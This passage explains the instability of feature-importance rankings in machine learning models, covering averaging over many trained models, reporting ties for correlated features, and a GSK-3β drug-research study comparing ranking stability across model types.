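The paper's remedy is to train many models, average each feature's score over them, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In simulations with ten features, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

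Close pairs need many more models. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 30% with an average of 25 and zero with an average of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models and every average of 50 would have used all of them. The paper's formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models to bring the flip rate to 5%.

The average also describes a typical result of the training procedure rather than the particular model a bank has deployed. An applicant who wants to know why that model rejected them still needs that model's scores. For someone who wants to know which features are useful in general, it is often more accurate to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the total score of a group of correlated features, which is more stable than the ranking within the group.

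### A stable ranking in drug research

In *Beyond Amyloid*, Nwadiugwu, Onwuekwe and colleagues (2024) used 212 molecular descriptors of each of 450 compounds to look for chemical properties of compounds that inhibit GSK-3β, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. Their support vector machine, logistic regression and random forest each gave the same top features on every run, but the neural network's rankings varied considerably. They could not produce a ranking for k-nearest neighbours. They suggest that the neural network's rankings may have varied because of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Its random starting weights may also have contributed.

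The stable rankings are not necessarily more reliable. A support vector machine or a standard penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so retraining it on the same data gives the same model and scores. A random forest uses random numbers in training, so its consistency is better evidence of reliability. Retraining each model on different samples of the compounds would be a stronger test. When Caraker and colleagues did this with boosted trees and kept the random seed fixed, 45 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 67 when only the seed varied.

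The three stable rankings also differed from one another. The support vector machine relied mostly on structural features, such as phenol groups, and the forest on electronic and physicochemical ones. The support vector machine's top five features included aromatic hydroxyl groups, phenol groups, and phenol groups without a certain kind of hydrogen bond. A phenol group is a hydroxyl group on an aromatic ring, so these three features largely count the same thing, and their order may mean little even if it never changes.
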